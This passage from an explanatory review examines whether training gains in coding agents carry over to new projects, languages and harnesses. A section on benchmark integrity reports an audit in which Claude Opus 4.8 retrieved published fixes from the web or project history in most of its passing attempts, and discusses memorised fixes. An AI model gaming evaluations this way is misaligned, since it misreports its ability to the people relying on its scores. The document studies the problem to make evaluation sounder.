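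The result is less clear for debugging. SWE-bench Pro is the only one of the six benchmarks devoted to repairs, and it had the smallest gain. If the two runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on that gain would be about five points, slightly more than the gain itself. The team checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark task, which is weaker than keeping whole projects out of training.

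Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training. The untrained model's failed attempts on DeepSWE were usually close, with the median passing 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task for the web framework FastAPI, which listed 20 requirements, it built nearly all of the feature but attached two functions to the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model passed all 137. On a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing tool to check it against, so it first wrote a compressor to produce test files. It also needed fewer steps on DeepSWE, where the median fell from 150 to 98.

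The team concludes that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new facts about software. The examples fit that conclusion, but the team mostly read tasks that the first version failed and the trained version passed, and any such sample will show the trained version doing better. Tasks that only the trained version failed could show whether it also picked up bad habits.

A second comparison covers only repairs. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at Huawei in three harnesses. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The system hides each project's history and restricts network access, so these gains are less likely than many others to come from copied fixes.

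### More projects or more bugs

A trainer with a fixed budget can collect many bugs from each of a few projects or fewer bugs from each of many projects. Newer collections draw on more projects. SWE-Gym used 11, while *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a collection with 5,200. The Qwen Team's SWE-Universe has more than ten times as many.

To test the value of variety, the SWE-smith team trained models on 700 successful repairs drawn from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, so each doubling added about the same amount. *POSEIDON* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific agents, which improved steadily as the share of source projects used rose from 20% to 100% and the amount of training data stayed fixed.

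*SWE-Bench++* (2025) compared the two options more directly. A model trained only on SWE-smith data solved 5 of 300 multilingual tasks. It solved 7 after the team added more solutions to the same problems, and 11 after the team added 145 trajectories from more varied projects. Only the gain from variety was statistically significant, though the two options differed by just four tasks.

Specializing in one project can also help. SWE-smith trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 700 repairs in SymPy, a mathematics library, using a version of the code older than any of the test bugs. The model solved 21.2% of later SymPy bugs, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on 100 projects. The same extra training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%, and both specialized models did only slightly worse on other projects. But the test had only 22 bugs, so each gain represents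 about two more bugs solved.

All of these experiments used imitation. Variety may matter at least as much in reinforcement learning, where the model can also discover shortcuts that work only in one project, but this has not been tested. The closest result is from self-play SWE-RL, in which training on 23 of the benchmarks' own projects did no better than training on a larger set of other projects.

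### Other programming languages

What an agent learns in one programming language may not transfer to another, even when the same mistake, such as a lost remainder, can occur in both. *Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition problems in one language, then tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the test language steadily improved the score, but training in another language helped little, averaged over ten of them, and sometimes made the model worse.

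They suspect that the model stores similar programs in different programming languages mostly separately. Pretraining text contains many translations between human languages, but rarely the same program in two programming languages. They therefore first trained the model to imitate solutions to 3,111 problems, each written in eight languages. Reinforcement learning in C++ or Python then transferred better, even to languages outside the eight. For some of the eight, reinforcement learning in Python worked better than reinforcement learning in the test language itself.

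Results on real bugs are more encouraging. BoostAPR trained only on Python repairs, but reinforcement learning raised its score on Java bugs by about ten points. Its model was four times the size of the Llama model, and repairing an existing codebase requires less new code, since the surrounding code shows the syntax. The test-writing agent in *EXECCRITIC* also trained only on Python but did far better in Rust than in Java, so success in one new language is weak evidence of success in another.

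### Another harness

LinkedIn's gains nearly disappeared when the team moved its model to a different pipeline. One possible remedy is to train in several harnesses at once, so that the model can't rely on the details of any one. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning on recorded attempts from four harnesses raised its average score in those harnesses by 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on how they calculated the advantages. In a fifth harness, which the model had not trained in, its score changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

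The choice of calculation matters because some harnesses make a task easier. Suppose four attempts in harness A all pass and four in harness B all fail. If each harness has its own group, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from these attempts. If all eight attempts form one group, those in A get +1 and those in B get −1, so the model learns to act as it did in A, even where that only worked because of A's tools. In the experiment, combining the harnesses let the model learn from more attempts but did not reliably improve its performance in the fifth harness.

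The choice of harness mattered far more than the training. Averaged over all versions of the model, the score was 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands. The model solved few tasks and reinforcement learning added little, so there was hardly any gain to transfer. The team also trained the model on stored attempts instead of new ones it generated as it improved. The experiment shows that using several harnesses doesn't guarantee a useful result, but it doesn't show that a large gain would have failed to carry over.

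Larger gains seem to carry over at least partly to a new harness. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to repair code in one harness, with help from variants of that harness. Without further updates, the model still outperformed models trained with other methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower in both than in its home harness. The Surge model improved by 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a harness it had not trained in, although the team took the starting score from another organization's tests. It also solved four more of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks in Claude Code, which it had not trained in either.

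### What happens when the answers are out of reach

All these comparisons are valid only if the scores measure repair, but an agent that finds the published fix also passes. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model, which did not see which attempts had passed, concluded that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passing attempts. In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the merged change or the corrected file on the web. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's later history, which Cursor's older copies of the tasks still contained.

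Cursor then repeated the test in a sealed environment. It replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked the network, except for sites that supply software packages. These are some of the results:

| Model | Benchmark | Open | Sealed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
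| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 also dropped by less than a point. Of the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 came ninth in the open environment and last in the sealed one. A team that chose a model by its open score could therefore have picked one of the weaker models on the list for fixing bugs.

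The drop is only a proxy for cheating because it reflects how much the score depended on retrieved fixes, and an agent can retrieve fixes much more often than it needs them. If the audit covers the run that scored 87.1%, retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of that score and other repairs for about 32. Had Opus been unable to repair those bugs without retrieving their fixes, it would have fallen to about 32% on the same tasks when the environment was sealed. It scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve many of the bugs whose fixes it had copied.

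For the same reason, the tiny drop for Opus 4.6 doesn't prove that the model rarely copied fixes, since it may have looked them up mainly for bugs it could repair anyway.

The drop can also include losses unrelated to cheating. A sealed agent can't read online documentation or check when an old line of code changed, and two runs of the same model differ by chance. Some cheating may also remain. Package sites carry newer releases with the corrected code, which is where one of Xiaomi's agents found its answer. Sealing also can't remove a fix that the model has memorized. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, since telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to retrieve fixes.

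Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's score from 60% to 75% in an open environment but only from 50% to 54% in a sealed one. Most of the apparent gain in debugging would then be a gain in finding answers. Testing only the final model in a sealed environment wouldn't reveal this, because the gap between the open and sealed scores could have been just as large before training.

### Fixes the model remembers

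OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that its audit of hard tasks found faulty tests affecting at least 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report.

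The other reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their fixes in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Every model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the report for some tasks. GPT-5.2, given a short phrase from a Django report, recalled the file, the method and the new condition that fixed the bug. When a test requires a name that the report doesn't give, an agent working from the report has to guess it, but an agent that saw the fix in training may remember it, so a rising score can reflect better memory.

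In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised projects to measure how much models benefit from already knowing them. Their program rewords the bug report, renames files and functions, reorders the code and rewrites the part near the fault, without changing what the code does. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, can become `LedgerSuite`. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise lowered the scores of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect. The models also took more steps, over 80% of them spent exploring the code.

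The disguise might have lowered scores just by making the code harder to read. To check, the team applied it to SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026, which were newer than the models. The agents again needed more steps, but their success rates held up. The loss on the older benchmark therefore probably comes from removing names and patterns the models knew. Chen and colleagues did not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether training on public bugs makes a model depend more or less on familiar names.

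### Fresh and private tests

Replacing SWE-bench Verified has proved difficult. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Even a repaired version had tests that Rajan's attacks could get past.

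Fresh tasks such as those in SWE-rebench prevent memorization for a while, but become less effective as new models train on newer text. Private tasks stay effective longer. Those in CursorBench are also closer to ordinary requests. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual, and the descriptions are much shorter. However, no one outside Cursor can check the tasks. They also resemble the work Composer trains for, so a high score is better evidence of how Composer performs for Cursor's customers than of how it performs on codebases in general.

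### General skill or local habits

The strongest evidence for local habits comes from a study by Shibaev and colleagues at JetBrains. They took seven models that others had trained to do well on SWE-bench and tested them on four different tasks. Three tasks used code from Django, the project that supplies almost half of that benchmark. In the first, the model received a file with a broken method and an error trace, and had to correct the method in a single reply. The second was writing a missing method, and the third was completing a half-written one. The fourth task was solving competition problems unrelated to Django. The seven models did worse than the models they were built from in 18 of 28 comparisons.

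The repair task is the closest to debugging. Six of the seven models got worse at it, by 2.8 to 33.4 points, and all six had been trained to imitate recorded trajectories. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone and is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, rose from 46.8% to 51.3%. This is consistent with reinforcement learning producing broader skills than imitation, but with 359 test tasks the gain is within the margin of error, and most of the other models had a different starting point. Two of those models also sometimes ignored the required format, which is better evidence of lost flexibility than of lost knowledge of Django.

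A single average could hide such losses. *One to More, More to One* (2026) shows that some categories can get worse during reinforcement learning on a mixture of software tasks while the total improves.

Some gains suggest that training teaches a general skill, because knowledge of particular projects can't easily explain them. Self-play SWE-RL improved at repairing bugs described in ordinary language without training on any such descriptions. Mehta and colleagues cite their earlier experiment in which a model trained on office work, with no programming tasks, improved on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model can't have learned anything about the codebases from this training, but it may have learned to keep track of requirements and check its results, or just to use tools without mistakes over a long task.

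Cursor's team found that reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average success rate and the share of tasks it solved at least once in many attempts, on tasks held out of training. The second measure matters because critics argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model repeat solutions it could already find. Suppose a model solves one of two bugs half the time and never solves the other. If training makes it solve the first bug every time, its average rises from 25% to 50%, but the share of bugs it solves at least once stays at 50%. The rise in both measures therefore suggests that Composer 2 reached solutions it would seldom have found before. Those solutions weren't necessarily new to it, because training can turn a one-in-a-thousand success into a common one.

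On balance, the evidence suggests that agents learn a skill that extends beyond one project but does not cover programming in general. The best-supported gains are in working habits: reading the whole request, testing against it and preserving what already works. These habits carry over to unfamiliar projects when the agent still works through a similar loop of commands and results. They become less reliable when the tools change, and may disappear when there is no loop, as in the single-reply tasks at JetBrains. Model size may also matter, since the clearest gains come from models with 32 billion parameters or more and the weakest from models with 8 billion, but no study here varied size alone.

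A company can test whether the training carries over to its own code by holding out recent bugs from private projects and running the model on them before and after training, in a sealed copy of the harness it will use. The main obstacle is finding enough bugs. To detect a gain of five percentage points from a starting success rate near 60%, the company would need more than 700 if the two runs were independent, or fewer if it compared the results bug by bug.
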